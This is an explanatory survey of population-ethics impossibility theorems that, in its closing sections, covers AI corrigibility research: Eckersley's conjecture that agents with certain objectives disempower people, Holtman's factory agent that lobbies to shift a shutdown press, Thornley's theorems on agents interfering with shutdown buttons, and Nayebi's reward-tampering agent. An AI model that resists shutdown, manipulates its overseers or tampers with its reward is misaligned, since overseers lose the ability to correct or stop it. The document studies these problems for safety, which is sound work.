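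Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, objects on political grounds. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the unwelcome conclusions into AI systems that make decisions about human lives, such as those that help to allocate medical care, because there is no consensus about which conclusion to accept. This objection could hold even if Huemer is right about ethics.

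### Whether rival views are any less repugnant

The economist Dean Spears and the philosopher Mark Budolfson argue that the Repugnant Conclusion gives us no reason to prefer the average view, because that view has similar implications. Real choices add people to a world in which others have already lived. Suppose 1 million people have already lived in torment, at a welfare level of −100. Adding 1 million people at 100 would bring the average to zero, while adding 1 billion people at 1 would bring it to about 0.9. On the average view, it is better to add the billion people, whose lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) note in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that the philosopher Bill Anglin made a similar point in 1977.

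Two of Arrhenius's theorems lead to a conclusion of this kind, so the problem is not specific to the average view. Critical-level utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because adding people at welfare level 1 always lowers the score, but it then implies the Sadistic Conclusion. It also implies a milder version of the Repugnant Conclusion. With a critical level of 20, 81 million people at 21 are better than 1 million at 100. How bad this seems depends on what a life at 21 is like.

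A supporter of the average view can answer that these cases are less damaging. In the example, adding the billion people is better on the average view only because the earlier lives were so terrible. If the earlier people had been at 50, adding the million at 100 would have been better. On the total view, adding the billion is better however good or bad the earlier lives were. Spears and Budolfson have shown that avoiding every repugnant comparison is much harder than it seems, but someone might still reasonably prefer a view on which such comparisons are rarer.

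### What 29 researchers agreed on

In 2021, Spears and Budolfson joined 27 other researchers, including Tännsjö, Broome and Ng, in a short joint statement. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, think that the conclusion has received too much attention, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. They agree on three points:

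1. If a theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that is not enough to show that the theory is inadequate.
2. The fact that many plausible principles imply it is not a reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
3. Other properties of a theory are important and may prove decisive.

They do not say that the Repugnant Conclusion is true, and they neither endorse nor oppose the total view. They take no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable, or even whether it is well defined. They also do not support any population policy.

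The authors agree on these points for different reasons, and reject some of each other's. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion, as Huemer does, or read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Others think we can't say which lives are barely worth living until we know how to rank whole populations, and so can't use the conclusion to choose between rankings. Still others think outcomes should be judged by how they affect particular people. If the small and large populations contain entirely different people, and everyone in the large one has the best life available to them, there may be no reason on this view to prefer the small one.

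A practical response, similar to domain restriction in voting, is to consider only populations up to some maximum size. The Repugnant Conclusion assumes that a population can be as large as we like. Parfit's original version starts with at least ten billion people. If they each have a welfare of 100, and no more than 100 billion people could ever exist, then no possible population with a welfare of 1 each has a higher total. Arrhenius and colleagues argue that with a size limit, some rankings can satisfy suitably limited versions of all the axioms. They also suggest that different theories might recommend the same climate policy, so policymakers would not need to choose between them. Whether they do is partly an empirical question, unlike most of this debate. But a size limit would not stop the average view from implying the Sadistic Conclusion, because the earlier example needed only about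 2 million people.

The joint statement is good evidence that researchers with different theories can treat the Repugnant Conclusion as one consideration among others. It doesn't show how common this attitude is, because the signatories were self-selected and include neither Arrhenius nor Huemer. The signatories also deliberately left open which theory is best, whereas the specialists in Laslier's vote at least said which rules they approved.

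### What people say when researchers ask them

Because so much depends on intuition, it matters whether the intuition is widespread and stable. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with Americans recruited online. In the most relevant one, 213 of the 461 people in the final sample compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100, the greatest bliss imaginable, with a larger and less happy population. The rest compared unhappy populations. The researchers told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think hard.

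The table shows the average answers about happy populations, where 1 means the smaller population is definitely better, 4 means the two are equally good, and 7 means the larger one is definitely better.

| Larger population | First reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
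| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants cared about both the total and the average. Compared with 1,000 people at 100, they tended to favour 100,000 people at 90, but not 1 billion people at 50, although the billion have 500,000 times as much total wellbeing as the 1,000. The study did not test lives barely worth living, but Caviola and colleagues reasonably infer that people would reject the Repugnant Conclusion too.

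The last three rows also bear on Huemer's argument about large numbers. Making the population 10,000 times as large changed the average answer by less than 0.3 points. We can't tell from this experiment whether people fail to grasp the difference between 100,000 and a billion, or understand it and think that no number of lives at 50 could compensate for the lower average.

Another experiment, with a final sample of 482, tested mere addition. Participants compared 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 with the same people plus another 1,000 who were less happy and would never meet them. When the extra people were at 10, participants preferred the smaller population, with answers averaging 2.71 on first reaction and 3.39 after reflection. When the extra people were at 90, the averages were 4.17 and 4.48, slightly in favour of the larger population. Many people therefore seem to reject the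 first step of Parfit's paradox when the added lives are much worse than the existing ones. Parfit told Arrhenius that most people find it easy to believe that such additions make things worse.

However, the same concern for averages led participants to answers that few philosophers would defend. When the original 1,000 people were in extreme suffering, at −100, participants tended to think it better to add another 1,000 at −90, which raises the average but creates more terrible lives. They also contradicted themselves by saying, when asked in general terms, that it was good to create happy people who were less happy than average and bad to create unhappy people who were less unhappy than average. This makes it harder to use their rejection of mere addition as evidence against the axiom.

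Other experiments found that the answers depend on how researchers pose the question:

| Final sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 278 | What share of people must be happy for a world to be better than nothing, if happiness and suffering are equally intense? | 62% on average, though the commonest answer was 51% |
| 369 | Is it good to add a very happy person to a world, and bad to add a very unhappy one? | Yes to both, and about equally |
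| 789 | Is a happy civilisation better if it is ten times as large? | Yes for 10,000 people against 1,000, but no for 10 billion against 1 billion |
| 825 | If total happiness is the same, is a smaller and happier civilisation better? | Yes, by a wide margin |

In the first experiment, participants gave suffering more weight than happiness, but in the second they treated the two alike. The preference for 1 billion people over 10 billion may reflect worries about overcrowding, which several participants mentioned even though the instructions ruled it out. In an evaluation for the Unjournal, Stijn Bruers expresses only weak confidence in the finding that adding happy people is as good as adding unhappy people is bad. He expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose between, and thinks the answers might change if one option would avoid a repugnant conclusion.

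Caviola and colleagues also summarise an earlier survey by Spears, in which 46% of participants thought that a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one. 35% thought the same when the lives were merely good. Some participants were also worried about overpopulation.

In both experiments that asked people to reflect, their answers moved towards the total view. This gives Huemer some support, but the shifts were small, and most answers about happy populations that began below the midpoint stayed there. A single instruction to think hard is also a poor substitute for years of studying the theorems, and people who have done that still disagree.

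### What changed philosophers' minds

The formal work did eliminate some theories. Sider rejected his own theory because it favours inequality. Ng described a compromise but does not endorse it, and prefers the total view. Once someone has shown that a theory has an implication of this kind, its supporters can't dismiss the implication as a misunderstanding.

People who disagree about the remaining theories accept the same proofs but reject different axioms. Ng thinks that anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion should give up the principle that adding lives worth living never makes things worse. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson do give it up, and according to Huemer they accept even the stronger version of the Sadistic Conclusion. Erik Carlson questions whether the Sadistic Conclusion is unacceptable. Huemer finds both that conclusion and the claim that adding lives worth living can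 make things worse much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. Others question whether the ranking is complete or transitive. Arrhenius finds the arguments for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion unsatisfactory and has kept looking for axioms that are harder to reject.

Parfit spent decades looking for a theory that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In a paper published in 2017, he called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because an implausible conclusion is not enough to justify rejecting a strong argument. The theorems had been known for years by then, but he had changed his view of how much an intuition should count against them. Zuber and colleagues quote this passage with approval, but admit that he might never have agreed with their three points.

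## Leaving some populations unranked, or ranking them in a cycle

Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion chain several comparisons together. In Parfit's paradox, A+ seems at least as good as A, and B seems better than A+, so by transitivity B is better than A. Someone who dislikes this result can accept both comparisons and deny that "better than" is transitive. A less drastic response keeps transitivity but drops completeness. As Parfit noticed, the argument fails at its first step if A and A+ are unranked.

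### From a year of agony to a very long hangnail

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin deny transitivity. Their main argument compares a series of painful experiences, as in this version from Nebel's *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2018).

| Experience | Duration | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | Excruciating agony |
| 2 | 2 years | Slightly less than 1 |
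| 3 | 4 years | Slightly less than 2 |
| 4 to 25 | Doubles each time | Falls slightly each time |
| 26 | About 33.6 million years | Mild, like a hangnail |

In a sequence of pains that starts with a year of the worst imaginable torture and ends with 33.6 million years of a hangnail, each pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts twice as long. To many people, each pain seems worse than the one before, because doubling the duration matters more than slightly reducing the intensity. By transitivity, the hangnail is then worse than the torture, yet many people would rather have the hangnail. Rachels and Temkin accept all these judgments, so they think "better than" can form a cycle, as majority preferences do in Condorcet's example.

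Rankings might form a cycle because different factors may be relevant to different comparisons, an explanation Rachels (1998) credits to Temkin. In Parfit's paradox, inequality might count against A+ when we compare it with B, but not when we compare it with A, because the extra people's existence harms nobody. We could then hold that A+ is no worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that A is still better than B.

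The philosophers Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the pain argument resembles Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. If the intensity starts at 100 and falls by 25, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, it never drops below 50. Every judgment about neighbouring experiences could then be true without the series reaching a pain as mild as a hangnail. Carlson replies in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that the argument works if the same small reduction is acceptable at every step, or if people can distinguish only a finite number of intensities. Both assumptions are plausible, so the objection fails as a defence of transitivity.

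A better reply is that some of the judgments are mistaken. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* (2008) attributes the circle partly to a mental shortcut called similarity-based decision-making. When two options are nearly alike in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide based on another. Neighbouring experiences differ little in intensity, so we focus on their durations. But the 25 reductions in intensity we ignore add up to the difference between torture and a hangnail. This could explain why people make the judgments, but it doesn't show which of them is false.

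Nebel argues that the judgments lead to something even harder to accept than a cycle. Suppose each experience belongs to a life that also contains three years of ecstasy, just enough to make the first life neither good nor bad overall. Each life still seems worse than the one before. The fourth, which has eight years of severe pain, is surely bad. Anything worse than a bad life is also bad, so all the later lives are bad, including the one with the hangnail. But the first life, which isn't bad, seems worse than the hangnail life.

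This argument doesn't assume transitivity, so Rachels and Temkin can't dismiss it by rejecting transitivity. They would have to say that something worse than a bad life might not be bad, which is like saying that someone taller than a tall person might not be tall. Nebel concludes that we should reject the original argument, and tentatively compares it to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap.

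Even if Nebel is wrong, a cyclic ranking gives poor guidance, because whichever option we choose, another one is better. Most population ethicists who want to change the structure of the ranking have therefore preferred to leave some populations unranked.

### A range of critical levels

Broome uses the name "intuition of neutrality" for the common belief that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. This can't mean that the world stays exactly as good as before. Arrhenius and colleagues compare adding some people with very low positive wellbeing to adding the same number with very high wellbeing. If both additions left the world exactly as good as it was, they would be equally good, but the second is clearly better. Gaps in the ranking avoid this problem, because two options can both be unranked against a third even though one is better than the other.

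Critical-range views add such gaps to critical-level utilitarianism. They give each population a score for every critical level in a range. One population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level. If each scores higher at some level, they are unranked. Broome defends a version in which it is indeterminate which level in the range is the true one. The philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Mozaffar Qizilbash instead think that unranked populations are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

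The table below applies a range from 0 to 4 to the populations in the proof of Arrhenius's second theorem.

| Population | Score at critical level 0 | Score at critical level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 96 million |
| 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million | −200 million |
| 100 million at 2 | 200 million | −200 million |
| 100 million at 3 | 300 million | −100 million |

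The first population has the lowest score at level 0 and the highest at level 4, so it is unranked against the other three. No number of people at 3 is better than the million at 100, so the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

It does not escape the theorem, though, because it violates the Quality Condition, which requires some happy population to be at least as good as any crowd at 3. It does satisfy Dominance Addition, which in Arrhenius's exact wording requires only that the change not make things worse. That is equivalent to "at least as good" when a ranking is complete, but it also allows the first two populations to be unranked. No ranking with gaps can satisfy all the axioms together. If the million people at 100 were at least as good as the crowd at 3, they would be better than the crowd at 2, and so better than the second population. The change from the first population to the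 second would then make things worse, which Dominance Addition rules out.

Incompleteness makes the violation milder, because the view ranks neither the crowd nor the happy population above the other.

### Broome's objection

Broome pointed out that neutral additions can also cancel losses. Thornley illustrates this problem in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* (2022), using the same range, from 0 to 4. The first two rows below are his example, and the others extend it.

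| Population | Score at critical level 0 | Score at critical level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One person at 20 | 20 | 16 |
| That person at 19, one more at 2 | 21 | 13 |
| That person at −100, 61 more at 2 | 22 | −226 |
| That person at 30, six more at 2 | 42 | 14 |

In the second row, one person is worse off and the only other change is a supposedly neutral addition. The combined change should therefore be bad, but the two populations are unranked. In the third row, the original person's life has become terrible, yet 61 neutral additions are enough to keep the new population from ranking as worse. In the last row, neutral additions likewise keep a large gain from making the new population rank as better.

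Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because a change that would otherwise be good or bad can count as neutral if it also adds people. This matters in practice because many large policies affect how many people will exist. A policy that harms everyone alive today might not count as worse than the alternative if it also leads to enough extra births.

Rabinowicz and some others accept greedy neutrality. Thornley thinks it becomes very hard to accept when the added lives contain some happiness and nothing bad. Suppose such lives are at 1, and compare a million people at 100 with a million people in torment at −100. If we add 67 million of the mildly happy lives to the first population, its score at level 4 falls to −105 million, while the second population's is −104 million. The first population is then no longer better than the second, although it contains no suffering.

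Thornley attributes the trouble to where critical-range views put the gaps in the ranking. These views rank any two populations of the same size, because subtracting a critical level for each person takes the same amount from both totals. But gaps seem to arise within a single life. Thornley imagines a child who must eat a hundred peas to get some jelly. The trade may be neither worth making nor worth refusing, and that may still be true with one pea fewer.

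His alternative measures happiness and suffering separately and allows a range of exchange rates between them. For example, happiness might have a weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to suffering. A life with 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering then scores 1 at the lowest weight on happiness and 2 at the highest. A life with 10 and 6 scores 0.4 and 3.6. The second life is worse at the lowest weight and better at the highest, so the two are unranked. A life with a little happiness and no suffering scores above zero at every exchange rate, so adding it always makes things better and never cancels out a gain elsewhere.

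For the same reason, a large enough number of these lives is better than any given number of wonderful ones, so the view implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Thornley finds this tolerable because a life with no suffering would not even contain boredom. He suggests imagining a life of dreamless sleep with a gumdrop's worth of pleasure. This may make the conclusion less repugnant, but someone who wanted gaps to avoid it has gained little.

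### Imprecision, margins and Bader's view

In 2016 Parfit proposed another way to use gaps. He thought comparisons between very different outcomes are often imprecise, so that neither is better and slightly improving one wouldn't make it better than the other. This could block a long chain of comparisons, because "no worse than" isn't transitive when there are gaps. For example, with the range from 0 to 4, one person at 19 and another at 2 are no worse than one person at 20. One person at 19 alone is no worse than those two people, but is worse than one person at 20.

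According to Bossert, Cato and Kamaga's *The structure of critical sets*, populations usually go unranked because it is hard to decide what makes a life valuable and to compare different people's wellbeing. Their *Population ethics with thresholds* studies rankings in which one population must beat another by some margin, which can depend on how much they differ in size. The range from 0 to 4, for example, is equivalent to a single critical level of 2 with a required lead of at least 2 points for each extra person in the larger population.

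If no lead were ever large enough, we could compare only populations of the same size, which is the view of the philosopher Ralf Bader. On this view, B is better than A+, but neither is comparable with A, so Parfit's paradox can't arise. Nor can the Repugnant Conclusion, which compares a small population with a large one. We can still say that creating a happy person is better than creating a miserable one instead, because the number of people is the same either way. Thornley's main proposal for shutdownable agents has a similar structure, with time before shutdown in place of population size.

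But it also implies that a million people with wonderful lives are not better than a million and one people with awful lives. Thornley uses a similar comparison as an example of a clear-cut case. Broome's objection is even stronger here, because one extra person is enough to cancel any loss, whereas the critical range needed 61. A supporter of Bader could reply that we can still condemn harming people on grounds other than the goodness of outcomes. That would cover choices that harm existing people, but not a choice between creating a million wonderful lives and creating a million and one awful ones.

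### A hidden premise in Arrhenius's theorems

Views that leave some populations unranked violate at least one of Arrhenius's axioms. Lexical views seemed to avoid this by rejecting a premise that he had not listed as an axiom.

The philosopher Roger Crisp asks us to imagine a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who died at 77, and the life of an oyster, which is mildly pleasant and can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life a little better, but many people think no number of days could make it as good as Haydn's. A lexical view represents this by giving each life two numbers, one for higher goods such as autonomy and love, and one for lower goods such as mild pleasure. The lower goods matter only when two lives are tied on higher goods, just as the second letters of two words affect their order in a dictionary only when the first letters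 are the same.

If we add up both kinds of goods across a population and compare the totals in this way, a million people like Haydn are better than any number of oysters. In *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, Carlson (2015) proved that this ranking satisfies every axiom in four of Arrhenius's six theorems, including the sixth, which Arrhenius considers the strongest. Thomas (2018) also argues, in *Some possibilities in population axiology*, that the theorems fall short of their goal. In an earlier, unpublished paper, he made much the same criticism as Carlson.

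The theorems don't rule out the lexical ranking because they rely on a premise now called Finite Fine-Grainedness, which says that we can get from any level of wellbeing to any other in a finite number of slight steps. The case against transitivity made a similar assumption about pain. Arrhenius defended his premise by arguing that differences in wellbeing can't be infinitely fine. Carlson replied that this shows at most that each level has a next one above it. Suppose wellbeing consists of pairs of whole numbers, where the first number measures higher goods and takes priority. The level after (1, 1) is (1, 2), then (1, 3), and so on. Each step is slight, but no finite number of them reaches (2, 1).

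The other two theorems include Inequality Aversion, which the lexical ranking violates. Carlson finds that axiom less compelling than it looks, because it implies that giving an extra second of mild pleasure to each person in a large enough crowd is at least as good as raising a great many of them to the best life imaginable. Arrhenius derived the axiom from a more modest one about slight losses, but the derivation also depends on Finite Fine-Grainedness.

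Whether the premise is true depends on what makes a life good. Its defenders can say that autonomy and love can vary by small amounts, so a life with slightly less of them is only slightly worse. Carlson suggests that an excellent life needs many kinds of good, including knowledge, friendship and freedom. Any series of improvements from an impoverished life to an excellent one must at some point add a new kind of good, and he thinks adding one can't be an arbitrarily slight improvement.

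Thornley avoids this question in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* by using the fact that probabilities are fine-grained even if wellbeing isn't. One of Arrhenius's axioms implies that enough small gains for other people can make up for a slight loss to one person. Supporters of the lexical view will deny this if the loss is a whole higher good, such as autonomy. Thornley's version therefore requires only that enough small gains can make up for some tiny increase in the risk of the loss.

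The increase could be as small as 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. If someone had tossed a coin with that chance of landing heads a billion times a second since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be less than 1 in 10<sup>73</sup>. But if each tiny increase is acceptable in return for enough small gains, we can repeat the trade until the loss is certain. By transitivity, the small gains then make up for the whole loss, and Arrhenius's proof works again.

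The lexical ranking violates the new axiom because any drop in expected higher goods, however small, outweighs any amount of lower goods. Its supporters can still say that it satisfies the original axioms when outcomes are certain, though this helps little in practice because no real decision about population has a certain outcome. They can also accept the violation and say that mild pleasure for billions of people isn't worth a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> risk to one person's autonomy, but this is much harder to believe than Crisp's verdict on the oyster.

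Carlson and Thomas found a way out that Arrhenius had missed, and Thornley showed that anyone who takes it must accept an extreme attitude to risk. These results changed the options but didn't show which of the remaining axioms to give up.

### Eckersley's argument about AI

Eckersley applied the theorems to AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives. Engineers usually give such a system an objective that scores every outcome. The scores form a complete ranking, so the system must violate some of the axioms. Learning the objective from human judgments doesn't help if it still ranks every outcome. Eckersley therefore proposed two kinds of uncertain objective.

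One way to avoid the contradiction is to leave some pairs of populations unranked. Eckersley proved that at least two pairs must be unranked. When the ranking is complete, the axioms in these theorems form a circle, in which each requires one population to be at least as good as the one before. If only one comparison is missing, it follows from the others by transitivity and contradicts the remaining axiom. In the critical-range table based on Arrhenius's theorem, the two unranked pairs are the first and second populations, and the last and first.

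The other kind of objective gives probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another. Any complete and transitive ranking breaks at least one link in the circle, so the chances of breaking each link must add up to at least 100%. In a circle of *n* links, at least one link must therefore have a 1/*n* or greater chance of being broken. With four links, that is 25% or more.

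Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents with completely certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The paper doesn't prove this, and the exception could be large, because people who can switch an agent off threaten almost anything it might be trying to achieve.

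Eckersley thought the largest difficulty with gaps was how an agent should act when its options are unranked. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good or do research to break the tie. He admitted that none of these is ideal, though some would work in some applications. A medical system could reasonably refer an occasional hard case to a doctor. But if neutrality is greedy, the hard cases may include most decisions that affect how many people are born. The doctor would then face the same conflict between axioms, and doing nothing also affects who will exist.

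### Choosing between unranked populations

Gaps in the ranking cause no problem when one option is still better than every other. For instance, if a climate policy scores highest at every critical level in the range, we don't need to know which level is right. Arrhenius and colleagues similarly suggest that different theories might recommend the same policy.

When no option is best, we need a further rule for choosing. If the rule is to use the middle of the critical range, our choices follow a complete ranking, and the Sadistic Conclusion applies to them even if it doesn't apply to our judgments about which population is better. If we may choose any option as long as no other is better than it, a series of permissible choices can leave us with a worse population than we started with, as in the sequence from one person at 20 to one person at 19. Artificial agents with incomplete preferences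 also face this problem.

Suppose the only options are to create a million people at welfare level 100 or 100 million people at level 3. The critical-range view ranks neither above the other, so if we may choose any unbeaten option, we may create the larger population. Many people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion probably want a theory that forbids this choice.

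## The shutdown theorems and their conditions, one by one

The shutdown theorems are about artificial agents themselves, unlike the theorems Eckersley applied to AI, which were originally about populations. They grew out of a worry about off switches. Suppose someone is ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint that it has turned against humanity. Armstrong pointed out in *Utility indifference* (2010) that this may only give a very capable AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. He suggested making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

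### Five desiderata

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this worry into a mathematical problem. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. A corrigible system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and keeps doing all this as it modifies itself and builds other systems. That is a lot to formalise, so they studied one small part, an agent with a shutdown button.

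In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It always maximises expected utility. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two so that the agent meets five desiderata:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
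3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get anyone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises the utility function for normal work.

The simplest approach is to give the agent a fixed payoff for shutting down when someone presses its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that if this payoff is too low, the agent will give something up to make a press less likely. If the payoff is too high, the agent will give something up to make a press more likely, and might even deliberately cause harm so that its programmers want to switch it off.

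*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an agent with this problem. The agent runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. It can also make slightly fewer cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. When an electric car is worth 1 point after the press, the agent lobbies for a later press. At 2 points it doesn't lobby, because it can earn as much after the press as before. At 3 points it lobbies for an earlier press.

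A payoff that makes an agent indifferent to shutdown at the start may not keep it indifferent. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that later wins the lottery. It can now achieve more by staying on, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown.

### Thornley's narrower problem

Thornley concentrates on the shutdown button and leaves out broader requirements, such as repairing safety measures and accepting changes to the agent's design. He also considers only agents that could interfere with a shutdown, which excludes DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero. MuZero doesn't know that people can switch it off and couldn't stop them, so its preferences don't affect whether it shuts down.

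He calls this kind of work constructive decision theory. It is about how we want artificial agents to behave and how we can create agents that behave that way. Descriptive decision theory, by contrast, is about how agents actually behave, and normative decision theory is about how rational agents behave. A designer doing constructive decision theory might therefore want an agent to violate a condition that philosophers regard as a requirement of rationality.

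Soares and colleagues' theorems cover agents that maximise expected utility, while Thornley's cover any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions. These preferences are over trajectories and lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible trajectory. Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action if it strictly prefers another.

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorems that use it |
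|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | First, Second, Third |
| Transitivity | If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z | First, Second, Third |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step after each possible action, and uses this to judge the actions | First |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care in itself whether it tried to control the button, only about the rest of the trajectory | First |
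| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it | First |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one | First |
| Completeness | It has no preferential gaps | Second, Third |
| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between two trajectories if it achieves its goals equally well at every step and the button is pressed at the same time in both | Third |
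| Patience | It will sometimes give up something now for a large enough benefit later | Third |

### From preferring to stay on to protecting the switch

The First Theorem applies to agents that meet the first six conditions. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers staying on to shutting down, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers shutting down.

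Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if it does nothing. It can lower the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, and its choice has no other effects. If it prefers to stay on, the proof goes roughly like this.

1. By Backward Induction, the agent treats its three actions as gambles that give it a 50%, 90% or 10% chance of staying on.
2. It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button. By the two indifference conditions, the gambles therefore differ, as far as it is concerned, only in the chance of staying on.
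3. By Better Chances, it prefers a 90% chance of staying on to a 50% or 10% chance.
4. Transitivity joins these comparisons together, so the agent strictly prefers interfering to both alternatives, and interferes.

Option Set Independence lets us describe the agent's preference between staying on and shutting down without listing its other options. If the agent prefers shutting down, then by the same argument it raises the chance that the button is pressed to 90%.

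### Why a useful agent will have such preferences

An agent could avoid this result by having no preference about shutdown, but the Second Theorem shows why this is difficult. If an agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and has no preference between X and Y, then it prefers Z to Y whenever it prefers Z to X, and prefers Y to Z whenever it prefers X to Z. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y, and any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it to the other.

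Thornley illustrates this with an agent trained to discover facts. Its trajectory can be short or long, and it can discover between zero and five facts in either case. Among trajectories of the same length, it prefers those with more facts, as it must to be useful.

There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. Suppose the agent is indifferent between discovering three facts in a short trajectory and three in a long one. Because it prefers more facts to fewer in a long trajectory, it prefers four facts in a long trajectory to three in a short one, and three in a short one to two in a long one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory, which leaves at most six pairs without a preference. In the other 30 or more pairs, it prefers either the short or the long trajectory, so by the First Theorem it has a reason to interfere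 with the button.

Real agents won't have such neat preferences, but the problem gets worse as they distinguish between more outcomes. With 100 possible numbers of facts, an agent could lack a preference in at most 100 of the 10,000 pairs.

### Why the cost of interfering may not stop it

In the First Theorem, the agent loses nothing by interfering with the button. In practice, interfering would take time and computing power that the agent could use for its goals. The Third Theorem addresses this objection, since it is about how much a patient agent would sacrifice to interfere.

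| Trajectory | Facts at step 1 | Facts at step 2 | Shuts down at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 101 | Step 3 |
| B | 50 | 0 | Step 3 |
| C | 50 | | Step 2 |

A reasonably useful fact-finding agent should prefer A to B, since it discovers twice as many facts by waiting one step. Suppose it is also indifferent between B and C, because a step in which it discovers nothing is worth no more to it than having already shut down. By transitivity, it prefers A to C. It would therefore give up 50 facts at step 1 to avoid shutting down at step 2.

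An agent can also sacrifice money to bring about its own shutdown. A trading agent might be willing to give up £50 today to avoid losing £101 tomorrow. If it is indifferent between breaking even tomorrow and shutting down, it would also give up £50 today to make sure it shuts down before the loss.

Completeness requires an agent to prefer continuing, prefer shutting down or be indifferent. Thornley shows that a patient agent will make sacrifices in each case, and that a more patient agent will make larger ones. An agent willing to give up 90 facts now for 101 later would, on the same assumptions, give up 90 to avoid shutdown. The theorem is about preferences between trajectories, so it doesn't prove that a real agent will get the chance to make such a trade. But it undermines the hope that a useful agent will always find that interfering isn't worth the sacrifice.

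### Theorems with other assumptions

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a different kind of impossibility. The agent receives a reward at each step and maximises the total, with later rewards counting for less. Three further assumptions create the conflict:

- The agent can switch itself off, after which its reward is zero forever.
- It can tamper with its reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any it could genuinely earn.
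- Some states are catastrophic for humans, but the reward signal gives them a small positive value.

If the agent expects positive rewards from continuing, it won't switch itself off. If the largest genuine reward is 10 per step, tampering gives it more than 20, so it will tamper as soon as it can and neglect its work. The proof also describes an environment where the agent's best strategy is to go through a catastrophe, because that is the only way to reach a valuable resource. Nayebi concludes that no single reward signal can guarantee all of Soares and colleagues' desiderata across environments of this kind.

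Thornley's theorems concern the preferences of a trained agent, which may differ from the reward used to train it. He doesn't assume that the agent maximises reward, that it can tamper with anything or that its designers overlooked a catastrophe. Nayebi's agent always loses its future rewards by shutting down, whereas Thornley's may prefer shutdown and try to cause it.

The shutdown part of Nayebi's proof is also weaker than it first appears. An agent that declines to switch itself off is not the same as one that stops someone else from doing it, and the third desideratum already requires the agent not to seek its own shutdown. The argument depends more on tampering. Important parts of it would no longer apply if a designer could rule out tampering or rewarded the agent for shutting down. Nayebi instead proposes several separate rewards in a strict order of priority.

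Proving the theorems from other assumptions suggests other ways to avoid their conclusions. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) re-prove Thornley's results by assuming that a person's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task. They avoid the conclusions by making the value of shutting down depend on whether she has asked for it, and by giving her request priority over the task.

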